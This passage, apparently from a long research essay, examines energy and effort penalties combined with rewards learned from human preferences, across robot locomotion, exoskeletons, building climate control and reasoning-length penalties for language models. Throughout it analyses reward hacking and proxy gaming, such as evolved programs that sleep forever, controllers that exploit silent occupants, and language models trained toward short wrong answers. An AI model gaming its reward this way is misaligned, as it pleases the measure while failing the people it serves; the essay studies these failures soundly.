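In some of the other cases, a formula left out a cost. Lehman and colleagues describe a system that evolved repairs for faulty computer programs under a limit on processor time. It produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping didn't count as using the processor. In another project, physicists supplied a formula for the energy between carbon atoms, hoping to find new low-energy structures. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the formula, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. Krakovna's list of such cases includes an artificial-life simulation in which living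 used energy but giving birth didn't. One species evolved to move very little, mate often and eat its offspring.

Such exploits are often easier to catch than the other distortions. Twitching doesn't work in real water, so a hardware test reveals the exploit within minutes. People would also find twitching odd, so a reward learned from their comparisons should score it lower. Neither safeguard does much to catch less obvious errors. A robot that lands hard on real steps still works, and its energy use still looks lower under the formula. To catch that error, the maker has to measure the current from the battery and compare it with the formula's estimate.

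### Effort penalties on robotic hands

The study of robotic hands is unusual in testing effort penalties and a reward learned from people on the same tasks. The hands had five fingers and 24 joints each, and most tasks needed two of them. Five people made 1,000 comparisons in each of four rounds. Ding and colleagues then trained the hands on

combined reward = r_task + α × c × R

where r_task is a hand-written task reward, α is a fixed weight, and c is the average size of the task reward during training, which keeps R in proportion as the hands improve.

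For four of the tasks, they also tried replacing R with penalties on squared torque and on power. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Task reward only | With learned reward | With effort penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching | 74% | 62% | 63% |
| Handing over | 83% | 79% | 78% |
| Bottle cap | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| Pen | 66% | 78% | 38% |
| Average | 71% | 69% | 45% |

The penalties cut average success by 26 percentage points, a drop of more than a third. Most of the loss came from the bottle-cap task, where the fingers stayed almost straight and never twisted the cap. On catching and handing over, the penalties did about as well as the learned reward. The learned reward also lowered success, from 55% to 47% across the 17 tasks used to fit it.

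The penalties did not produce natural motion either. Ding and colleagues report fewer unnecessary movements but stiffer joints, with fingers twisted when catching and oddly stretched in two other tasks. This is the researchers' own description, as their raters compared only the original hands with those trained on the learned reward, not those trained with the penalties. Across the 17 tasks, the raters found the hands trained on the learned reward more human-like in 36% of trials and less human-like in 13%, and were unsure in 51%.

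The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the penalties. The researchers chose one pair of weights, scaled to each task's reward, and a smaller weight might have preserved performance on the bottle-cap task. They applied the learned reward to hands that had already been trained on the task, whereas the penalised hands seem to have trained with the penalties from the start, which makes a skill harder to discover. Each penalised result is an average of five runs that varied widely. The power term, as printed, is signed, so braking could have reduced the penalty. The study is good evidence that an effort penalty doesn't automatically make motion look natural, but only weak evidence about how much such penalties must hurt performance.

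In a further experiment, Ding and colleagues dropped the task reward from training and trained on R alone, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. On three tasks, R rose while the task reward stayed very small. Raters had judged only whether the hands looked human, so R contained little about whether they did the job. The same gap would matter with an energy term. If customers never judged how securely the robot holds a parcel, R does not reward a firm grip, and even a small λ favours a looser one.

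Ding and colleagues never trained with R and the effort penalties together, so their results don't show how the two interact. The most useful test would freeze a reward learned from people, train policies at several energy weights, and ask people to compare the results. Nayak and colleagues came fairly close to this test with their off-road robot, but changing their weight also changed the relative penalty for a collision. We therefore have only made-up examples of the loss from double counting or from unfamiliar motions.

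### How close the proxy has to be

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues seems to imply that an approximately right λ is not enough. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the robot may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

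The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. Suppose R is perfect apart from energy, the correct penalty is 0.02 per joule, and the combined reward uses 0.021. By mixing motions in different proportions, the robot can trade what people value for energy at almost any rate. Some change of policy therefore gives up 0.0205 units of what people value for each joule it saves, which raises the combined reward and lowers the true one. This needn't happen when there are only a few possible policies. If the robot can only take the high step or shuffle, any total penalty below 0.03 per joule ranks the two correctly.

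The theorem doesn't show how much people lose. If only the price is wrong, the loss is at most the error in the price multiplied by the difference in energy use between the trained policy and the best one. At a price of 0.021, which is off by 0.001, policies that differ by 50 J give a loss of at most 0.05 units. In the double-counting example, the limit is 1 unit and the actual loss is 0.5. A reward with a slightly wrong λ is therefore hackable in the formal sense but nearly harmless in practice. This limit doesn't apply when R itself is wrong, as with the dragging robot.

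The work on correlated proxies instead concerns how well the proxy tracks the true reward on an existing policy's behaviour. A high correlation can be misleading for energy, because existing behaviour may hardly vary in energy use. Suppose last year's controller always took the high step. Across doorsteps, the value to customers, excluding energy, had a standard deviation of 1 unit, and energy use varied independently with a standard deviation of 5 J. A combined reward that subtracts 0.04 per joule then has a correlation of 0.995 with a true reward that subtracts 0.02. Yet switching to the shuffle, which saves 50 J and loses 1.5 units of value, raises the combined reward by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

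Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward that accounts for how far the new policy moves from the old one:

true gain ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

Here r is the correlation and G is the gain in the proxy, with both rewards measured in their standard deviations under the old policy. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies behave. If the new policy spends all its time on behavior that took up a tenth of the old policy's time, D is 9. In the doorstep example, the shuffle's energy use is ten standard deviations below the old controller's, so D is at least 100. The bound then allows a loss of about half a unit, which is the loss that occurs. If the new policy does anything the old one never did, the theorem gives no guarantee.

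Liu and colleagues turn this bound into a training method that optimises the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Across five simulated environments, it did better in the worst case than an earlier method that only penalised distance from the old policy. Both methods keep the new policy near the old one, which is awkward for a maker who adds an energy term because the old controller uses too much energy. A saving of 50 J, unlike one of 5 J, falls outside the old controller's normal variation, so the maker needs new evidence about what customers think of the shuffle.

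## Whether people prefer what saves energy

An energy term would be much less of a worry if people tended to like whatever saves energy. It would then push the delivery robot in the same direction as its customers' comparisons, even with a badly chosen λ. The case for this view has four steps:

1. People and animals move in ways that save energy.
2. A policy trained to save energy will therefore move naturally.
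3. People prefer natural motion.
4. So saving energy can stand in for what people prefer.

Ding and colleagues relied on something like the second step when they expected human-like hand motion to be close to the lowest-energy motion.

But "energy" doesn't mean the same thing throughout. The first step is about metabolic energy, which a body gets from food and researchers estimate from the oxygen a person or animal consumes. For the delivery robot, E is the energy its motors use. An exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer move, involves both kinds, because the device uses its own energy so that the wearer can use less.

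### How economically animals move

Much of the support for the first step goes back to a 1981 study of horses by Hoyt and Taylor. Taylor (1985), in *Force Development During Sustained Locomotion*, recounts that within each gait the horses chose the speeds at which covering a given distance took the least energy. Faster or slower speeds took significantly more, and the minimum energy was the same for walking, trotting and galloping. *Physiological response to a breed evaluation field test in Icelandic horses* cites the same study as finding that forcing ponies into extended gaits can raise their oxygen use by up to 70%.

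Energy explains less about when animals change gait. Granatosky, Bryce and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-stride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds*, compared the speed at which animals switch gaits with the speed at which switching would start to save energy. Across nine species, including opossums, dogs and ostriches, energy savings did not predict the switch. Their findings suggest that animals change gait to keep their strides regular and avoid becoming unstable. They also cite an experiment in which people changed from a walk to a run, and their sense of effort fell by 26.2% while their energy use rose by about 16%.

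Taylor himself argued that animals change gait to reduce the peak stress in their muscles. When a dog went from a fast trot to a slow gallop, the peak force on the ground fell from 2.5 to 1.5 times its body weight, even though the dog had sped up.

People seem to respond to metabolic energy, or to something closely related. Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, describe earlier experiments in which people chose the step width that minimised their metabolic rate. When a knee exoskeleton made normal walking use more energy, its wearers settled into an unusual gait that used less. However, they didn't do so spontaneously outside the laboratory. The preference for saving energy therefore holds as a rough tendency, but a person or animal may still use more energy for the sake of stability, lower peak forces or a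 gait that feels easier.

### Training simulated people to save effort

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, tested something close to the second step. They trained simulated people with up to 90 muscles to walk, without recordings of human motion to imitate. The hand-written reward was

reward = speed score − effort − pain

The speed score is highest at 1.2 m/s. Effort depends mainly on the cube of muscle activity. Pain includes forcing a joint past its limit and loading a foot with more than 1.2 times body weight.

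Schumacher and colleagues needed the pain term because a simulated person could reduce muscle activity by over-extending the knees, so that the joint limits held the legs straight. A real person who walked like that would risk injury. The delivery robot could save motor energy in a similar way by resting its legs against the mechanical stops in its joints.

The simulated joint angles were within one standard deviation of human data for 73% of the gait cycle in a model with 22 muscles, 50% in one with 90, and 43% in one with 80 in a different simulator. These results are for the most human-like policy that appeared at any point in ten training runs. The researchers also used the match with human data to choose most of the reward weights. Their study is therefore good evidence that some mixture of speed, effort and pain leads to fairly human-like walking, but it doesn't show that saving energy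 alone is enough.

In *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023) report replacing their effort term with metabolic energy or cost of transport. Muscle activity was sometimes low, but the motion was further from human data than with the original term. They conjecture that minimising energy is too weak an incentive for human-like motion when the learning algorithm is flexible enough to find other ways to save energy.

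Kim and Lee (2024) found almost the opposite in *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards*. Their simulated person, with 120 muscles, learned to walk with a hand-written reward for low metabolic energy use and fell over immediately without it. Penalising squared muscle activity instead didn't work. The reward also favoured an upright body and a level pelvis, and each episode had to start with one leg raised because a model that started on both feet learned to jump. The final gait still had no arm swing, and the front of the foot landed first.

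The two groups used different body models and simulators, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. The results suggest that whether saving energy produces natural motion depends on the formula for energy and on what else is in the reward. The results from the walking robots are consistent with this. Without an energy term, the robots tapped their feet. Adding the term stopped the tapping, but their gaits were still unnatural on perfectly flat ground.

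### Natural motion and preferred motion

Little direct evidence supports the third step. Ding and colleagues' raters judged which hand looked more human-like, not which they would rather have. People also sometimes want motion that is neither natural nor economical. Christiano and colleagues' annotators taught a simulated robot to do backflips, and Merk and colleagues' annotator preferred drones that flew vertical loops.

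Dressage is a long-standing example with real animals. According to *Collisional mechanics of the diagonal gaits of horses*, the sport rewards horses for great activity "without regard for energetic efficiency". Two of its most advanced movements are the passage, a very slow trot in which the legs seem to hover, and the piaffe, in which the horse lifts its legs in diagonal pairs while hardly moving forward. A penalty on cost of transport would discourage the piaffe most, because the horse uses energy while covering almost no distance.

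Backflips and dressage are performances, and customers probably want less showy movement from a delivery robot. But they may still want it to lift its feet well clear of a step, or to slow down near a child, whether or not that saves energy.

### Preference and effort in the same person

Exoskeletons allow a more direct test of the conclusion because researchers can measure a wearer's preference and metabolic energy use in the same session. Wearers also use their own energy, so they have more reason to care about saving it than the delivery robot's customers have to care about its battery. None of the exoskeleton studies here trained a policy on a learned reward combined with an energy term, so they test only whether wearers prefer what saves energy.

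In *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans* (2017), Young, Foss and colleagues had ten young adults walk on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton driven by compressed air. The exoskeleton helped either with flexion, which swings the thigh forward, or with extension, which drives it back. Each person walked for ten minutes in each of nine conditions: four timings of flexion, four of extension, and one with the power off. After each change, they nodded to show whether they preferred the new condition to the previous one.

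The ten participants' preferences showed no significant link to metabolic savings (p = 0.752). If the two were unrelated, a link at least as strong as the measured one would appear by chance about three times in four. A modest link may still exist, because a study of ten people with about eight answers each could easily miss it.

Nine of the ten people preferred flexion, although extension tended to save more energy. At the best timing for the group, extension cut metabolic cost by 8.4% compared with the unpowered device, and flexion cut it by 6.1%. Averaged over all timings, the paper's figures are 3.88 watts per kilogram of body weight for extension and 3.92 for flexion, a difference of only about 1%. At their own best timings, four of the ten people used less energy with flexion. The difference in energy was larger between the powered and unpowered conditions, and people tended to prefer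 the powered one, which typically saved them energy.

Young and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. People may have been unable to sense how much metabolic energy they were using, or they may have cared more about something else, such as stability or comfort.

There is good evidence for the first explanation. Medrano and colleagues changed the assistance from ankle exoskeletons every two minutes and asked ten people whether they were now exerting themselves more. The average person needed a 22.7% change in metabolic rate to answer correctly 75% of the time, but this threshold varied a lot between people. By the paper's formula, someone with the average threshold would be right about 66% of the time for a 14% change, which is roughly what good exoskeletons save, and 56% of the time for a 5% change. The timings that Young and colleagues tested differed in average energy use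 by about 5% at most within flexion or extension, so their participants could hardly have based their preferences on the energy saved, even if saving energy was all they wanted.

The second explanation also has support. In *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, people compared two ways of controlling a hip exoskeleton and did not necessarily prefer the one with the lower metabolic cost. Most found that the controller driven by their own muscle signals had better timing and helped more, but some preferred the other because every step felt nearly the same. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) lists comfort and stability among the many factors in a wearer's experience.

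If people want to save energy but can't sense it, a reward learned from their comparisons will leave that preference out, and a separate energy term can supply it. If they knowingly give up some energy for predictability, the same term works against their preference. Comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases, but telling people how much energy each setting used and asking them to compare again might.

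### Letting wearers choose

In Young and colleagues' study, people could only accept or reject settings. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people a remote control to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton's assistance while they walked. Participants took 10.9 minutes on average to find a setting they liked. Walking with that setting used 16.6% less metabolic energy than walking with the exoskeleton producing no torque, and every participant saved at least 12%. The researchers estimate a saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing the exoskeleton.

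The energy savings may have had little to do with preference, although this result seems to favour the view that preference and energy agree. Moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride didn't significantly change metabolic energy use. Schäfer and colleagues compared the chosen settings with these small variations and with zero torque, but not with a standard setting for everyone, which might have saved almost as much. When energy use varies this little between settings, it doesn't conflict with preference, but it doesn't help predict which setting a person will choose either.

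The assistance also made people feel less in control of their own walking. Their average score on a questionnaire about the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions, fell from 0.80 out of 1 with zero torque to 0.49 with the preferred assistance. Only one of the 11 felt more in control with assistance. An energy term would include the metabolic saving but not this loss of control. The participants could adjust only the timing, with the peak torque fixed at 12 newton-metres, so they could not trade some of the saving for more control.

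Schäfer and colleagues point out that earlier studies of self-tuned assistance didn't measure how much metabolic energy wearers used. In one of these studies, *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022), 24 people adjusted the strength and timing of ankle assistance by feel. They settled on a preference in 105 seconds on average and returned to similar settings in repeated trials, so such preferences are at least partly consistent. In the University of Michigan's article about the study, *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), Rouse lists the effect of preferences on wearers' energy among the next things to find out.

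Preferences may also change with practice. Ingraham and colleagues' inexperienced participants came to prefer stronger assistance as the experiment went on. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people's energy savings kept growing with training for about 109 minutes of walking, and none of their own participants had worn an exoskeleton before. Someone who wears one for a full working day may notice fatigue that a two-minute trial doesn't reveal, which would bring their preferences closer to what minimizes metabolic cost. The existing studies, mostly of healthy young adults on treadmills, can't rule this out.

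### When saving effort also makes people faster

The best evidence that energy and people's choices can go together comes from older adults. In Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, ten people over 65 wore ankle exoskeletons on a treadmill that matched its speed to theirs. The researchers asked them to walk at a comfortable pace, so the speed was their own choice. Over four sessions, software tried 96 patterns of assistance on each person, looking for the lowest value of

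cost = (T/T₀)² + (M/M₀)²

where T is the time taken to cover a metre, M is the metabolic rate, and T₀ and M₀ are the values in normal shoes.

| Change with optimised assistance | Compared with zero torque | Compared with normal shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen speed | +7.8% | +3.6% |
| Metabolic cost | −19.2% | −12.7% |
| Metabolic energy per metre | −25.0% | −15.6% |

Only the differences from zero torque, not those from normal shoes, were statistically significant. Eight of the ten people both walked faster and used less energy than with zero torque. If walking faster at a comfortable pace reflects what people want, then they can save energy and move at a speed they like better.

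But the software was optimising for both speed and metabolic cost, and optimising for one alone may not improve the other. Lakmazaheri and colleagues cite an earlier study of younger adults that optimised assistance only for speed. Its participants' metabolic cost ranged from 31% below normal walking to 78% above it. One of the older adults also walked faster under nearly all the assistance patterns, but had a higher metabolic rate.

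The formula also contains a hand-chosen weight. Starting from normal shoes, it treats a 1% saving in time as worth the same as a 1% saving in metabolic energy. Lakmazaheri and colleagues chose equal weights because nobody knew how much older adults value each, and they expected people to prefer balanced improvements. They did not formally measure participants' opinions of the result, although some participants volunteered that they preferred the exoskeletons to normal shoes. Even after about four hours of practice, the participants' step rate was 42% more variable than in normal walking, so they were probably still learning.

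### Whose energy the term saves

All these results concern the wearer's energy. An energy term in an exoskeleton's reward might instead penalise the electricity that the device uses, and there the conflict with preference is easier to see. Switching the device off saves the most electricity, but Young and colleagues' participants tended to prefer having the power on. (Their device delivered roughly the same energy in every powered condition, so the study can't show whether people care about smaller differences.)

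Ingraham and colleagues measured preferences ranging from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres of peak torque. If heat in the motor windings grows with the square of torque, the highest setting produces about six times as much heat as the lowest at the same timing. Since the inexperienced participants came to want more torque, a fixed penalty on electricity would probably conflict more with their preferences as they got used to the device.

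Saving electricity could still benefit wearers indirectly, because a more efficient device can carry a smaller battery. In *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*, Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023) estimated the burden of wearing a device through auctions in which people named the payment they wanted for two more minutes of uphill walking. The lowest bidder walked and received the second-lowest bid, which gave everyone a reason to name their true price. On average, the assistance alone was worth 33.8% to the wearers, but wearing the switched-off device was worth −31.8%. The net value for all 16 participants was 5.8%, which was not significantly different from zero. A lighter battery would reduce some of the burden of wearing the device, though the auctions didn't separate weight from discomfort or noise.

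The delivery robot's customers are further removed from energy than any exoskeleton wearer, because they neither supply the motor energy nor feel it. They may dislike visible waste such as tapping, but that is a poor guide to choices between good gaits. Suppose the robot has three ways to climb a doorstep:

| | R | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping its feet rapidly | −5 | 600 |
| High, sure step | 5 | 150 |
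| Low shuffle | 3.5 | 100 |

Customers like the high step more than the shuffle, but the shuffle uses the least energy of the three motions, and the robot learns to shuffle if λ is above 0.03 per joule. R and energy use have a correlation of −0.97 across the three motions, almost entirely because of tapping. Tapping loses at every λ, so this correlation doesn't help the maker choose λ.

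## Comfort and energy in buildings, quality and cost in language models

Unlike the delivery robot's customers, people in a heated building usually feel it within a few hours when the controller saves energy, and they can undo the saving at the thermostat. Language models involve a similar conflict, since users want good answers and operators pay for the electricity. Experiments in both fields use something like the combined reward R − λE, but few of them learn R from people.

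### Watts against degrees

In most of this work, a controller changes the thermostat settings of a simulated building every 10 or 15 minutes. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, use the standard reward (HVAC means heating, ventilation and air conditioning):

reward = −(1 − w) × a × P − w × b × D

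P is the system's power in watts, D is how many degrees the temperature is outside a comfort range, and w is the weight on comfort. The constants a and b bring watts and degrees to a similar scale. The researchers picked them by experiment, so w = 50% doesn't mean that anyone values comfort and energy equally. They also set the comfort range, at 20 to 23.5 °C for most of the year in an office building, and no part of the reward comes from the people in the building.

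They trained controllers with comfort weights of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for the office and for a data centre, each in three climates. More weight on comfort generally meant less time outside the range, and the biggest improvement came between 25% and 50%. The formula may explain why. Dividing it by w × b expresses the penalty for each watt in degrees, and this penalty is proportional to (1 − w)/w. Across the four weights, that ratio falls from 3 to 1, then to a third, then to zero, so the first step removes most of the incentive to save energy. In two cases, comfort was slightly worse at 100% than at 75%. Further runs at 95%, 97% and 99% gave nearly the same results, so the equipment had probably reached its limit.

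Extra comfort usually took more power, but in the office in a cool climate, the time outside the comfort range fell with hardly any increase in consumption. A controller can also easily use little power if it neglects comfort. In the same building and climate, one that chose its settings at random used 25% less power than a simple rule-based controller, but left the office outside the comfort range 63% of the time instead of 26%.

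In the data centre, at equal weights, the best learning algorithm earned a higher reward than the rule-based controller in all three climates. In the cool climate it used 5.5% less power but spent 30% of the time outside the temperature range, while the rule-based controller spent almost none. The reward depends on how many degrees the temperature is outside the range, not on the share of time spent there. Manjavacas and colleagues plotted these deviations for the hot climate, where they stayed below 0.7 °C. The reward is no higher when the temperature is well inside the range, so the controller saved power by keeping it near the limit. Servers can probably tolerate that better than people can.

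In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reward for a simulation of eight zones at a test site in Morocco. They trained two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, apparently with the same weight.

| Controller | Energy per year (kWh) | Time with any zone outside 20–26 °C |
|---|---|---|
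| Rules | 8,330 | 46.6% |
| PPO | 8,126 | 15.4% |
| SAC | 6,034 | 37.8% |

If the weights were the same, changing only the algorithm raised the saving from 2% to 28% and more than doubled the discomfort. A designer who has chosen a weight still doesn't know which trade-off training will produce.

SAC did worst in the most crowded zone, with eight people in 16 square metres. They heat the room quickly, and the controller did not adjust for this in advance. The reward also adds up degrees across zones without counting people, so the penalty for being one degree too warm is the same in a zone with eight people as in a zone with three. To certify that every zone would stay within the range, Ziadi and colleagues retrained PPO with a comfort weight of 99%, which leaves the energy term almost no influence.

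### What silence means

A controller can also learn about comfort from the occupants' own behaviour. Liang, Say and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, did this with thermostat overrides. Their controller turns the heating or cooling on or off every 15 minutes, and an occupant who disagrees can reverse the decision. It trains to minimise

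cost = β × discomfort + (1 − β) × electricity cost

The electricity cost uses the wholesale price at the time, so a joule costs more at some hours than at others. A market price for energy is an advantage that robot designers lack, but it gives a value for only one side of the trade-off. Nobody knows how much money an override is worth.

The discomfort term depends on what the occupant does:

- If the occupant overrides the controller, the cost depends on how many overrides came in the previous four hours, with recent ones counting most.
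- If somebody is home and doesn't override, the controller gets a small bonus.
- If nobody is home, discomfort is zero.

This method penalizes overrides directly instead of fitting a separate reward R to them. The occupants were simulated, but the record of when people were home came from a real household. A simulated occupant prefers 22 °C. If the controller is doing the wrong thing, the chance of an override in any 15-minute period is 11% when the room is 1 °C off, 44% at 2 °C and 100% at 3 °C.

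As printed, the formula adds up the earlier overrides but not the current one. A second override lowers the reward by 1.65 units if it comes 15 minutes after the first and by 1.07 if it comes two hours after, but an isolated override removes only the bonus. A controller could therefore let conditions in the room drift until somebody objects, about once every four hours, and lose almost no reward.

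The bonus for silence is a bigger problem. Liang and colleagues justify it by saying that a lack of feedback suggests no immediate change is necessary. But occupants may also be silent because they are asleep, don't know how the thermostat works, or have given up on it. Silence and discomfort evidently often go together, since the same paper cites reports that only 19.4% of occupants actively use programmable thermostats and that 15% to 28% remain dissatisfied even when they can set the temperature.

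Christiano and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers, but here every quarter of an hour without an override counts as mild approval. Overrides that turn the heating on also use more electricity, so energy use is lowest when an occupant sits in a cold room and never complains.

To test what happens when people respond less, the researchers trained the controller with occupants who always responded to a large enough deviation, then capped the chance of an override at lower values, down to 50%. The total cost fell slightly because fewer overrides meant less measured discomfort, but the rooms were not noticeably more comfortable. The actual temperature error hardly changed when the controller had perfect forecasts of who would be home, and changed by up to about 12% when it had no occupancy information.

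This was a mild test of occupants giving up, because a 50% cap makes no difference until the room is more than 2.1 °C from the preferred temperature. The researchers also didn't retrain the controller on the quieter occupants, so it could not learn to take advantage of their quietness.

Retraining would probably make things worse. Suppose that letting a room cool from 21 to 20 °C saves electricity worth 0.2 units of reward every 15 minutes, and that the reward subtracts 1 unit for each override. If occupants are fully responsive, the colder room adds 0.33 units of expected override penalties, which is more than the saving, so the controller keeps heating. If people become half as likely to override at any temperature, the added penalty is only 0.17 units and the controller lets the room cool. When people stop overriding because it doesn't help, the controller therefore learns to act as if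 they don't mind the cold. Some may plug in a fan heater, whose electricity the reward doesn't count.

Even with responsive occupants, comfort was mediocre. Averaged over all the tested weights and levels of occupancy information, the temperature was more than 3 °C from the preferred value for 10.2% of the time that people were home. The figure was 3.1% for a rule that ran the system whenever somebody was home, though that rule made no adjustment for expensive hours.

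### When doing nothing looks most efficient

A wearable sensor can provide information about people who don't complain. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used an existing dataset in which 14 people wore sensors for heart rate and skin temperature during everyday life and repeatedly voted on whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. For each person, the researchers fitted a model that predicts the vote from the sensors and the weather. A controller then chose a temperature change between −5 and +5 degrees, and trained on

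reward = predicted chance of wanting no change − penalties for size, switching and energy

This is unusually close to the combined reward R − λE, with R fitted to real people's votes. The energy term is much less realistic because the dataset has no indoor temperatures or power measurements, so "energy" is a proxy calculated from the size of the intervention. The reward already has a separate penalty for size, so it penalises the same change twice.

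| Controller | Chose no change | Predicted comfort | Comfort per unit of "energy" | Balanced agreement with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 97.8% | 0.668 | 0.254 | 33% |
| Contextual bandit | 81.7% | 0.700 | 0.210 | 37% |
| Deep Q-network | 38.6% | 0.678 | 0.203 | 46% |

Q-learning had the best comfort per unit of energy while making almost no changes. The last column averages each controller's agreement with people who wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither, counting the three groups equally. A controller that always answers "no change" gets 33%, and Q-learning was no better than that at recognising when somebody was too hot or too cold.

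The ratio favours inaction. People in this dataset seem to have wanted no change about 70% of the time, so a controller that does almost nothing provides most of the available comfort, and dividing by its small energy use makes it look excellent. At zero energy the ratio is undefined, just as the cost of transport is undefined for a robot that doesn't move. A better measure would divide the comfort gained over doing nothing by the energy used to gain it.

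The energy figures are also hard to interpret. Ihianle and colleagues report an average intervention of about 2.6 °C for Q-learning. But if Q-learning left the temperature alone 97.8% of the time and could never change it by more than 5 °C, the average over all steps can't exceed 0.11 °C. The 2.6 °C figure may be an average over only the steps with an intervention, in which case the ratio doesn't account for how often each controller intervened.

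A walking robot that stands at the bottom of the steps has not delivered the parcel, but a building controller that does nothing may be right, because a room at a pleasant temperature needs no action. This makes an inactivity solution harder to spot in a building, since on most days it looks like good control. To find it, the designer has to look at the minority of occasions when somebody wanted a change.

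The personal models also varied in accuracy, averaging about 71% but ranging from 39% to 93% depending on the person and the choice of inputs. For one participant, the model was right 89% of the time but agreed with the votes no more than expected by chance, probably because that person nearly always voted for no change. A controller trained on such a model would gain little reward by acting, with or without an energy penalty.

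### Why short wrong answers can win

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one takes computation. Output length is therefore a common stand-in for energy use, and it can affect energy use more than model size does. *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 8B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, used 2,142 J per question on a set of science questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, used 196 J. DeepSeek-R1 was also more accurate, at 93% compared with 80%.

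Suppose a designer gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.00005 points per token from every answer. On a hard problem, the model can reason for 8,000 tokens and be right 30% of the time, or guess in 100 tokens and be right 2% of the time.

| | Reason | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Charge every answer | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015 |
| Charge only correct answers | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.02 |

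Penalising the length of every answer rewards guessing, so training favours short wrong answers, just as an energy penalty can favour standing still. Penalising length only in correct answers removes this advantage, because a wrong answer receives zero reward at any length. The reward is then correctness multiplied by (1 − length penalty). This product needs a natural zero, which checkable answers provide.

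### Penalties on correct answers can still hurt

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, found that a length penalty can lower accuracy even when it applies only to correct answers, as their plain penalty does according to its formula. They trained two small reasoning models on competition mathematics. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill: accuracy | Tokens | DeepScaleR: accuracy | Tokens |
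|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.0% | 6,612 | 72.5% | 4,522 |
| Trained without a length penalty | 68.1% | 6,061 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
| Plain length penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
| Their method | 68.5% | 4,908 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

The plain penalty cut about a quarter of the tokens but lowered accuracy by around 4 points compared with training without a penalty. The paper's own method saved nearly as many tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. ThinkPrune, a 2025 method that limits the length of answers during training, fell in between, at 66.7% and 72.1%. None of these runs seems to have applied a linear penalty to wrong answers as well, so the table doesn't measure how much exempting them helps.

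Peng and colleagues give two explanations for the loss. One concerns the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and both have 4,000 tokens. With the penalty above, each gets a reward of 0.8 and the average is 0.2, so each is 0.6 above average, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. Both lose credit for length even though they are equally long, because the wrong answers count as zero. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. In this example the penalty shrinks that by the same fifth, so the final figure is 1.73 with or without the penalty.

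Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when every answer in the group is correct. The answers then differ only in length, so the division cancels the size of the penalty, and a tiny penalty per token pushes towards short answers as hard as a large one. This is another form of the scale problem, and it should affect easy questions most. The results are consistent with that. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the plain penalty shortened DeepScaleR's answers from 1,700 tokens to 224 and cut accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME25, the hardest benchmark, accuracy fell by only 3.6 points.

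The researchers' other explanation is that a fixed penalty doesn't suit every problem, since hard ones need more reasoning. Their method compares the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers, limits how much an extreme length can count, and multiplies the penalty by the share of answers in the group that were correct. This scaling leaves hardly any length penalty on problems that the model usually gets wrong. Without it, accuracy on AIME25 was 21.9% instead of 26.5%, while an easier benchmark showed no real difference. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The delivery robot's maker could borrow the idea by lowering λ on steps that the robot often fails to climb.

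### A router that pays for energy by rank

Siddiqui and colleagues reduced energy use by choosing between models instead of shortening the models' answers. They ran nine models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 3,000 benchmark questions and recorded the energy the graphics processor used for each answer. They then trained a small language model, the router, to read a question and pick one of the nine to answer it. Because they had every model's answer to every question, they could look up the result of any choice in a table, but no such table exists for a robot's gaits.

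The router's reward is

2 − λz if the answer is correct, −1 if it is wrong

where z is the model's energy rank for that question, from 0 for the cheapest to 1 for the most expensive. At λ = 0.4, even the most expensive correct answer earns 1.6, so no energy saving can make a known wrong answer better than a correct one.

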